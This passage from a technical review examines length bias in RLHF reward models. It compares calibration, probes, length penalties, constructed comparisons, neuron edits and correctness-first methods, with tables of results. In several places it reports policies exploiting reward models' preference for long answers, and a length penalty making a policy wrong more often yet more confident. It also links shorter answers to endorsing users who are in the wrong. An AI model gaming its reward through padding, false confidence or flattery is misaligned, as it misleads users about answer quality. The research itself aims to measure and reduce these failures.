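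| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made three reward models switch from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K, it instead left all five models favouring longer answers, probably because harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, which makes the pooled curve slope downward. Only the AllenAI model lost much accuracy there.

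The probe did better. It moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero in all five models on AlpacaEval and raised the win rate in four of them. On GSM8K, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, though accuracy hardly changed except in DeBERTa.

The AllenAI model is the exception. The probe nearly eliminated its within-prompt correlation with length, yet its win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst in the table. The direction that the probe removed may have carried information about quality as well as verbosity. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate rose slightly. So the within-prompt correlation is a better check than the pooled one, but we still can't tell from it whether the selected answers improved.

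Lamparth and colleagues count the AllenAI result for the probe as a failure, along with the calibration results for the AllenAI and Skywork-Qwen-8B models. They can't tell whether these failures are overcorrection or harmful substitution, because they didn't measure confidence or any other feature of the selected answers.

These effects are small, and the measure is imperfect. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when they changed only the length it was told to write. A correction could therefore gain or lose a few points just by changing the length of the selected answers. Calibration also has a strength setting, which the researchers held at its default of 1.

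Huang and colleagues had more favourable results when they trained policies with DPO on preference pairs labelled using calibrated rewards. Length-controlled win rates were higher than with uncalibrated rewards, by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for those based on Gemma 2 9B. The same correction can evidently help in one setting and harm in another, which is consistent with the theorem.

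### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning, using rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a length penalty of $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of $\lambda$, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the policy had to write an answer and say how likely that answer was to be right.

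| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$ the policy was also wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. None of this happened at $\lambda = 0$, so the penalty caused it, not reinforcement learning in general. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 4$ the changes in accuracy and confidence are too small to distinguish from chance.

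The researchers classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution. They treat TriviaQA accuracy as true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature. Accuracy fell and confidence rose, whereas overcorrection would require confidence to stay the same. The steady MMLU score suggests that the policy didn't become less capable overall.

Their proposed mechanism is plausible. Language models tend to hedge and qualify when uncertain, which makes their answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty discourages the hedging and leaves the reward for confidence in place.

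But the classification doesn't establish this mechanism, because it requires only that accuracy fell and confidence changed, not that the change in confidence caused the fall. Accuracy dropped by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, so something else may have caused most of the drop. A penalty that removed useful content and also raised confidence slightly would receive the same label. The researchers say a direct test would compare reward scores with stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, holding length fixed, but they haven't run one. They also didn't check whether the policy refused more questions.

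TriviaQA is also a narrow measure of true reward. The policy was trained on general requests, and the experiment doesn't show whether its answers to them got better or worse.

A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training run, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

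### Two reasons why quality can fall

When true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes, Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The first is that the attribute was spurious, but the developer subtracted too much for the optimized policy's answers, so a smaller correction would have helped. The second is that the correction removed an informative component, as when a length penalty removes credit for the safety step in the light-switch answer. They expect that rescaling the correction cannot fix this second problem.

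To tell the two apart, they propose varying the strength of removal. If $\hat w L$ is the fitted length term, the developer optimizes a policy against

$$r_c = r - c\,\hat w L$$

for several values of $c$ between 0 and 1, with $\beta$ held fixed. If some value gives higher true reward than no correction at all, the original correction was too large. If none does, the developer concludes that it removed an informative component.

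### The test on the two-variable model

The two-variable model shows what this test measures. With $g = 0.5$ and $d = 1.5$, the raters' judgement gives length a weight of 2, of which only 0.5 is deserved. Removing a fraction $c$ leaves a weight of $2(1-c)$. If length $L$ and other merit $U$ are independent under the reference policy, the optimized policy's average quality is

$$J(c) = \frac{g(1-c)(g+d) + 1 - g^2}{\beta} = \frac{1.75 - c}{\beta}.$$

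This falls steadily as $c$ rises, so every removal lowers quality, even when it removes undeserved credit for length. Quality falls because removing a reward term at fixed $\beta$ weakens the optimization, as in the earlier example of a deleted length-like term.

A developer can separate this effect from a change in what the reward measures by multiplying each corrected reward by a constant so that its standard deviation matches the original's. The table shows average quality with and without this rescaling for $\beta = 1$.

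| Share of length term removed | Remaining weight | KL divergence without rescaling | Quality without rescaling | Quality with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.38 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 2.06 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.89 |

With rescaling, removing 75% of the length term works best, because it leaves length with exactly the weight it deserves. Removing all of it is worse, but still better than no correction. Without rescaling, full removal looks like a severe overcorrection, and because no partial removal helps, the test classifies this as the loss of an informative component. Both columns use the same reward model, rater bias and value of length.

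Without rescaling, quality in this model is linear in $c$, so if full removal lowers quality, every partial removal does too. The test result therefore depends only on whether length and quality are positively correlated, not on the raters' bias. The same is true of both worked examples in the paper, where the change in true reward is proportional to $c$. With rescaling, some removal helps whenever $d$ is positive, so the test shows whether the reward gives length too much weight, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

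Neither version shows whether length is causally relevant to quality. In the paper's example of overcorrection, the deleted feature has no effect on true reward and only correlates with quality under the reference policy. No partial removal helps there, so the test indicates a lost informative component even though the feature is spurious. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this.

The opposite mistake is possible too. With a milder bias of $d = 0.3$ and rescaling, full removal lowers quality from 1.15 to 1.02, while removing 37.5% of the length term raises it to 1.18. The test would indicate that the correction was merely too large, but it was too large because the excess it removed was real quality signal. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a weaker correction could recover the loss, but it doesn't explain the loss.

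Best-of-N selection avoids the scaling problem because multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order. In the example, the five strengths of removal rank in the same order under best-of-N as in the rescaled column. Many reinforcement learning implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation during training, which has a similar effect, but they calculate it from the policy's changing answers rather than the checking data. Researchers who report such a test should say what their training code does to the rewards.

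### What published methods have measured

Lamparth and colleagues did not run the strength test on the calibration or probe methods, so we don't know what caused those failures. Their training run comes closest to such a test. TriviaQA accuracy was 0.56 without a penalty, 0.52 at half strength and 0.41 at full strength, so neither strength helped. A lighter penalty might still help, since they tried only two strengths.

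Fein and colleagues varied how strongly they removed reward models' preference for stated confidence, and the best strength differed between models. But they measured the effect on fixed answers, without optimizing a policy.

Existing results sometimes suggest why a policy got worse after debiasing. When Singhal and colleagues balanced a set of dialogues by length, the reward model's correlation with length barely changed, but the resulting policy lost to the standard one in most comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such a small correction is very unlikely to have been too large. The reward model may instead have lost an informative component or shifted to another bias, though the smaller training set could also explain the result.

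Their survey of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning found none that reported enough to establish success:

- Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. These include length balancing, as well as the calibration and probe methods in the best-of-64 test.
- Twelve report better policies but don't measure a stated set of other spurious features. *ODIN* and the independence penalties of Wang and colleagues are in this group.
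- Thirteen don't isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers.

The middle group should not count as failures, because a correction that really improved a policy's answers was worthwhile even if confidence also shifted. The missing measurements matter mainly because the reported gains usually come from a single judge or benchmark, which could miss a loss elsewhere, as MMLU did in the training run.

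### A short measurement protocol

Much of this protocol follows the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, with rescaling built into the strength test.

1. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't share the raters' habits, such as checkable answers or a judge with different instructions from those behind the reward. Include tasks where a good answer has to be long, and report each task separately.
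2. Rescale the corrected reward to the original's standard deviation on a fixed set of answers, and report the standard deviation before rescaling.
3. Optimize against the original and corrected rewards, using best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run. Repeat this with at least two reference models from different families.
4. Compare the optimized answers on quality, length, stated confidence, sycophancy and formatting, with confidence intervals.
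5. Measure the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt as well as across the whole dataset.
6. Repeat the comparison with 25%, 50% and 75% of the correction, and publish the whole curve. Do this even if full removal improved quality, because a weaker correction may improve it more.

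## Methods that try to remove only the spurious part

A designer can estimate the total weight on length, $g+d$ in the two-variable model, from raters' choices, but not how much of it is $g$ and how much is $d$. Removing only $d$ therefore requires other information. Lamparth and colleagues name three possible sources: interventions, gold labels (trusted measurements of quality), and the assumption that some relationship stays constant across distributions. Recent methods use the prompt, rewritten answers, assumptions about the bias, or a check of whether the answer is correct.

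### Letting the prompt set the credit for length

The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues rests on the observation that some questions call for longer answers than others. Its reward model has a quality head $r_Q$, a length head $r_L$ and a third head $w$ that reads only the prompt. The score is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

As in *ODIN*, a correlation term moves length information out of the quality head and into the length head. But the final score still includes the length head, weighted for each prompt by $w(x)$.

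On WebGPT, the adaptive model was slightly more accurate than the standard one (63.2% against 62.2%). It made errors on 30.5% of pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and 46.6% where they chose the shorter, compared with 19.5% and 64.2% for the standard model. Suppose again that correcting the labels would not change these error rates. The adaptive model is then more accurate than the standard one if the longer answer is better in fewer than 61% of pairs, and more accurate than the balanced one if the longer answer is better in more than 40%. Annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, so the adaptive model would be the most accurate of the three even if they made quite a few of those choices out of habit.

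The policy trained on it also beat the standard policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 28%, even though its answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). It won more often than it lost whether annotators had chosen the longer answer or the shorter one.

The gains in accuracy were less consistent in four further tests. The adaptive model beat balancing and *ODIN* in all four, but scored below the standard model in three, by 1.2 points with Llama 3 8B, 0.3 with Vicuna-13B and 1.7 on technical questions.

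The main weakness is that $w(x)$ is learned from the same human choices as the rest of the model. Suppose length deserves a weight of 0.5 on requests for explanation and 0 on simple factual questions, and raters add 0.3 out of habit on both. The weights that best fit their choices are 0.8 and 0.3. The model correctly learns that explanations deserve more credit for length, but both weights still include the 0.3 that comes from habit. Bu and colleagues show that their model's reliance on length follows human preferences across question categories more closely than *ODIN*'s does, but a model that had learned the raters' habits would also show this pattern.

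In *CoLD*, the adaptive correction failed when applied to reward models that score the steps of maths solutions. When the corrected reward models selected the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy fell by 0.3, 4.4 and 3.9 points for the three models that wrote the solutions, and the selected solutions became longer. A maths problem gives some indication of how much work it needs, but not of which steps in a particular solution are padding.

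Some users state the length they want. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, use such requests by keeping the answer fixed and comparing prompts. For example, the 41-word answer about the light switch suits a request for "under 50 words" better than one for "at least 200 words". Training on this comparison uses

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big).$$

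Any bonus in the score that depends only on the answer's length appears in both terms and cancels. The model therefore can't get this comparison right by favouring long answers, and has to learn what the request means.

Because the bonus cancels, these comparisons also don't penalize it. It can shrink only through other training pairs, or because learning to recognize length requests makes the model less likely to reward length itself. Cai and colleagues apply the idea to reward models and to DPO, aiming to improve compliance with length requests and reduce bias. Compliance is the easier goal to justify because the user sets the standard. But most prompts contain no length request, and a response that meets a request for 200 words isn't necessarily good.

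### Constructed comparisons and who decides what is padding

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create the comparisons that ordinary data lack. They start with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, and proceed in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites answers in two ways. Content-fixed versions keep the meaning and change the length, for instance by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed versions stay in the same length bin and change the content, for instance by removing a detail.
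2. A small classifier checks whether each rewrite preserved or changed the meaning as intended.
3. A reward model scores the original pair and then the pair with one answer replaced by a content-fixed version. If its preference flips in more than half of these comparisons, the researchers count the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of pairs.
4. They retrain the reward model on the flipped comparisons, and on pairs in which an original answer beats a degraded version of similar length.

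The degraded versions are the most promising part. If GPT-4o-mini replaces the safety step in the light-switch answer with equally long but less useful text, the reward model learns that the step has value apart from its length, which none of the independence penalties teaches.

The flipped comparisons are riskier. For example, compressing the 41-word answer to 23 words keeps its content, including the safety step, but makes the wording dense. If the reward model still scores it above the 24-word answer, which lacks the safety step, the step is still rewarded. But if the dense wording lowers the score enough to flip the preference, training teaches the model to prefer the answer that omits the safety step. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between answers of the same length reflects content, but it could also reflect clarity, tone or formatting.

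The classifier rejected only about 1% of length-fixed rewrites and even fewer content-fixed ones, so what counts as padding depends largely on GPT-4o-mini. The permitted edits include cutting repeated sentences and changing the format, but a repeated warning or numbered steps may help a beginner. No human judged whether the removed words had been useful to the person asking. In the pairs where the retrained model learns to favour the shorter answer, the new label also reverses the original annotators' choice.

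The reward models' benchmark results are poor. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%, so the model no longer scores the wrong answer higher most of the time, but it is only at chance. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. For RewardBench 2, Kim and colleagues report a rise from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the baseline's five category scores average 29.3%, so accuracy appears to have fallen.

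Reinforcement learning with the retrained reward model nevertheless raised the policy's length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B from 19.0% to 37.2%. The plain win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though answers were 45% shorter. A reward model that performs near chance on benchmarks can evidently still improve a policy, perhaps because it no longer rewards padding. The win rates all come from one type of automatic comparison, so they don't rule out losses on tasks that need long answers.

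### A more accurate curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, assume that earlier corrections fail because they treat the bias as linear in length. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network then learns to predict its score from length alone, and they train the reward model further on the preference loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its score and this prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the predictions stay up to date as the scores change.

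The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate of best-of-8 selection against a fixed reference model.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Win rate, best of 8 |
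|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy where the longer answer won as a sign that the model lost a shortcut, not judgement. Accuracy would also drop if the model had stopped giving length the credit it deserved, so the accuracy figures can't distinguish the two explanations. The win rates support the first, and *ODIN* gained less with both models. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected model's labels also had higher win rates, with answers about 30% shorter.

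But a closer-fitting curve doesn't help separate the bias from the quality signal. The function of length that correlates most strongly with the score is the average score at each length, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell]$. Removing all correlation with it makes the average score the same at every length, which is also the target of Huang and colleagues' calibration. Both methods remove the deserved credit for length along with the bias, and a closer fit removes more of that credit.

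Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation between length and human preference is zero, since thorough explanations with evidence tend to be longer and some users ask for detail. If the right correlation were 0.2, for example, a designer could set that as the target, but their method provides no way to find the number.

### Editing selected neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, assume instead that the bias occupies a small part of the network. They measure five attributes on 500 benchmark examples: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They then find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each attribute, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace those neurons' activations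 with their median values. This changes 1.7% of neurons in GRM, a small model, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one.

The method is meant to estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the answer on the score when the selected neurons are held fixed. This isolates quality only if those neurons encode nothing but bias. A neuron that responds to the number of distinct facts in an answer would also correlate with length, and fixing it at its median would remove useful information.

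In practice, the edit removed little. The table compares it with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The win rates are for Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on pairs that each reward model labelled.

| Reward model | Correction | Accuracy, longer answer better | Accuracy, shorter answer better | Longer answer chosen when labelling | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
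| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| GRM | Neurons | 90.2% | 89.4% | 51.7% | 41.9% | 50.1% |
| GRM | Calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 51.2% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 47.1% |

FsfairX has a clear length bias, and after the neuron edit it still chose the longer answer about as often as before. The policy's win rates rose by 1.7 and 1.5 points, but weaker length bias can't be the reason. Shinoda and colleagues describe the lack of trade-offs as an advantage over calibration. For FsfairX, the more obvious explanation is that a very small correction does very little harm. The GRM results support the method better, because the gains were larger and the bias fell somewhat, although the plain win rate dropped slightly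 with Gemma 2 9B as the policy.

The number of neurons to edit is a strength setting that has to be tuned, and a poor choice could remove too much or too little. The researchers used the same 500 examples to search for the best combination of numbers across the five attributes, which gave totals of 21,500 neurons for GRM and 1,900 for FsfairX.

### Splitting the representation without naming the bias

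Most corrections need a list of attributes. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$. The score depends only on $z^c$. Four further terms shape the split:

- A bottleneck penalizes the amount of information in $z^c$.
- A similar penalty limits $z^{nc}$.
- A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither becomes empty.
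- An adversary tries to predict the raters' choices from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

No part of this objective identifies causes. If raters favour length out of habit, length helps predict their choices. The adversary then pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the preference loss draws it into $z^c$, where it affects the score. Only the bottleneck counteracts this, by removing features that do little to predict choices relative to the information they take up. Those features may reflect rater habits, but they can also include rare signs of quality, such as the safety step.

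The experimental results were better than this argument suggests. In the researchers' test with a stock opening phrase, the factored model lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while the standard model lost 11.4. The factored model reached 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty, which requires the designer to specify the phrase in advance.

InfoRM, a comparison model with a bottleneck but no second part, lost 4.0 points, so the bottleneck may account for about three quarters of the protection. But in reinforcement learning on maths, training with InfoRM lowered the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%. Accuracy rose to 74.0% with the factored model and 67.8% with the standard reward model.

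Yang and colleagues also measured how the average score varied with length among the preferred maths solutions. The factored model's average was nearly constant, but the other models gave longer solutions lower scores. This is a sensible test because most of these solutions should be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model would still reward length on open-ended questions, where longer answers may contain more of what the user needs.

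### Checking correctness first

When answers are checkable, a designer can hold correctness fixed directly. *CoLD* uses labels that mark each step of a maths solution as right or wrong. It trains a reward model together with a bias estimator, which learns from inputs with added noise so that it picks up verbosity more easily than meaning. The final score is the reward model's output minus the estimator's output and a fixed penalty per token. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, best-of-16 accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the selected solutions became 41% shorter. For two other models, accuracy rose by about one point.

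In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program often checks the final answer and no learned reward model is necessary. The remaining problem is that models write ever longer chains of reasoning, which cost time and money. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, explain why penalizing this length from the start can fail. They study a common formula that compares several attempts at the same problem:

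$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths among the attempts. A correct attempt receives $\lambda_i$ in addition to its reward for correctness. A wrong attempt receives $\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ is negative and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three attempts have 100, 900 and 1,100 tokens, and a right answer earns 1 point. If only the shortest is wrong, the totals are 0, 0.7 and 0.5, so the correct answers still score highest. But if all three are wrong, the totals are 0, −0.3 and −0.5. These scores differ only because of length, so the model learns only to stop sooner. Early in training, when most attempts at hard problems fail, this discourages the longer reasoning that might have led to a solution. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, outputs became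 very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell.

Their alternative applies the length term only when the answer is correct, it is longer than the shortest correct attempt by more than a set tolerance (200 tokens for logic puzzles), and the current batch's accuracy is within 5 points of the best so far. In the example, both correct attempts now get the same bonus, and when all three are wrong, none gets a penalty.

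The table gives results on the logic puzzles, with lengths in tokens.

| Length control | Accuracy | Average length during training | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Penalty in a separate stage after training | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Reward scaled by length | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Correct answers penalized beyond a fixed limit | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Three conditions | 93% | 889 | 535 |

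The 14-point gain over no control didn't carry over to mathematics. In one maths setting, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.0%, but average length during training fell by a third. Scaling the reward by length reduced accuracy in the same setting to 35.5%.

The fourth row suggests that restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't enough by itself. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a reward that subtracts a small amount per token from correct answers and gives wrong ones zero. It attributes the resulting losses partly to the penalty not matching the difficulty of the problem. Hard problems need more reasoning, so a uniform penalty affects them most. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, for a given model and question, both very short and very long reasoning reduce correctness.

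Researchers don't agree on why accuracy falls. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that correct-only penalties are stable but leaves the mechanism as an open question. The example with three wrong attempts probably explains part of it. *DLER* (2025) attributes the fall in accuracy more to inadequate optimization than to the form of the penalty, and reports better accuracy for a given length by cutting off long answers under an improved training procedure. Even so, one of its runs on a small dataset shortened answers by 55% and lost accuracy on some tasks. Merging the model's weights from before and after training recovered the accuracy, with answers still 47% shorter.

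Correctness-first methods can still remove too much if their check for correctness is narrow. A test that checked only whether the new light switch works would count the safety step as excess length. This matters more for an explanation written for a beginner than for a chain of reasoning that nobody reads.

### What each approach needs

A designer rarely has gold labels for open-ended requests. The prompt is always available, but it doesn't show which part of the raters' preference for length is habit. Edited answers are the most practical source of new information, because a language model can produce them for almost any prompt. They help only if the designer can trust the model to identify padding correctly, so people who know the subject should check at least a sample of the edits.

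| Approach | Gold labels | Edited data | Causal assumption | What the designer must tune | Does the need hold in open-ended tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent weight | No | No | Raters' preference for length on each kind of prompt is deserved | Weights of the loss terms | Doubtful, because habits affect every kind of prompt |
| Explicit length requests | No | Prompts with length requests | The request states the length that the user wants | Mix of ordinary and length-request pairs | Only when users state a length |
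| Constructed comparisons | No | Rewritten answers | Content and length can vary separately | Threshold for calling a pair biased | Partly, if someone checks the edits |
| Fitted curve | No | No | Average quality is the same at every length | Strength of the penalty | Often not |
| Selected neurons | No | No | Neurons that track the attribute carry no quality signal | Number of neurons | Unknown |
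| Factored representation | No | No | Habits predict choices less efficiently than quality does | Weights of the four extra terms | Unknown |
| Correctness first | Yes | No | Length beyond what correctness requires has no value | Tolerance and strength of the penalty | Rarely |
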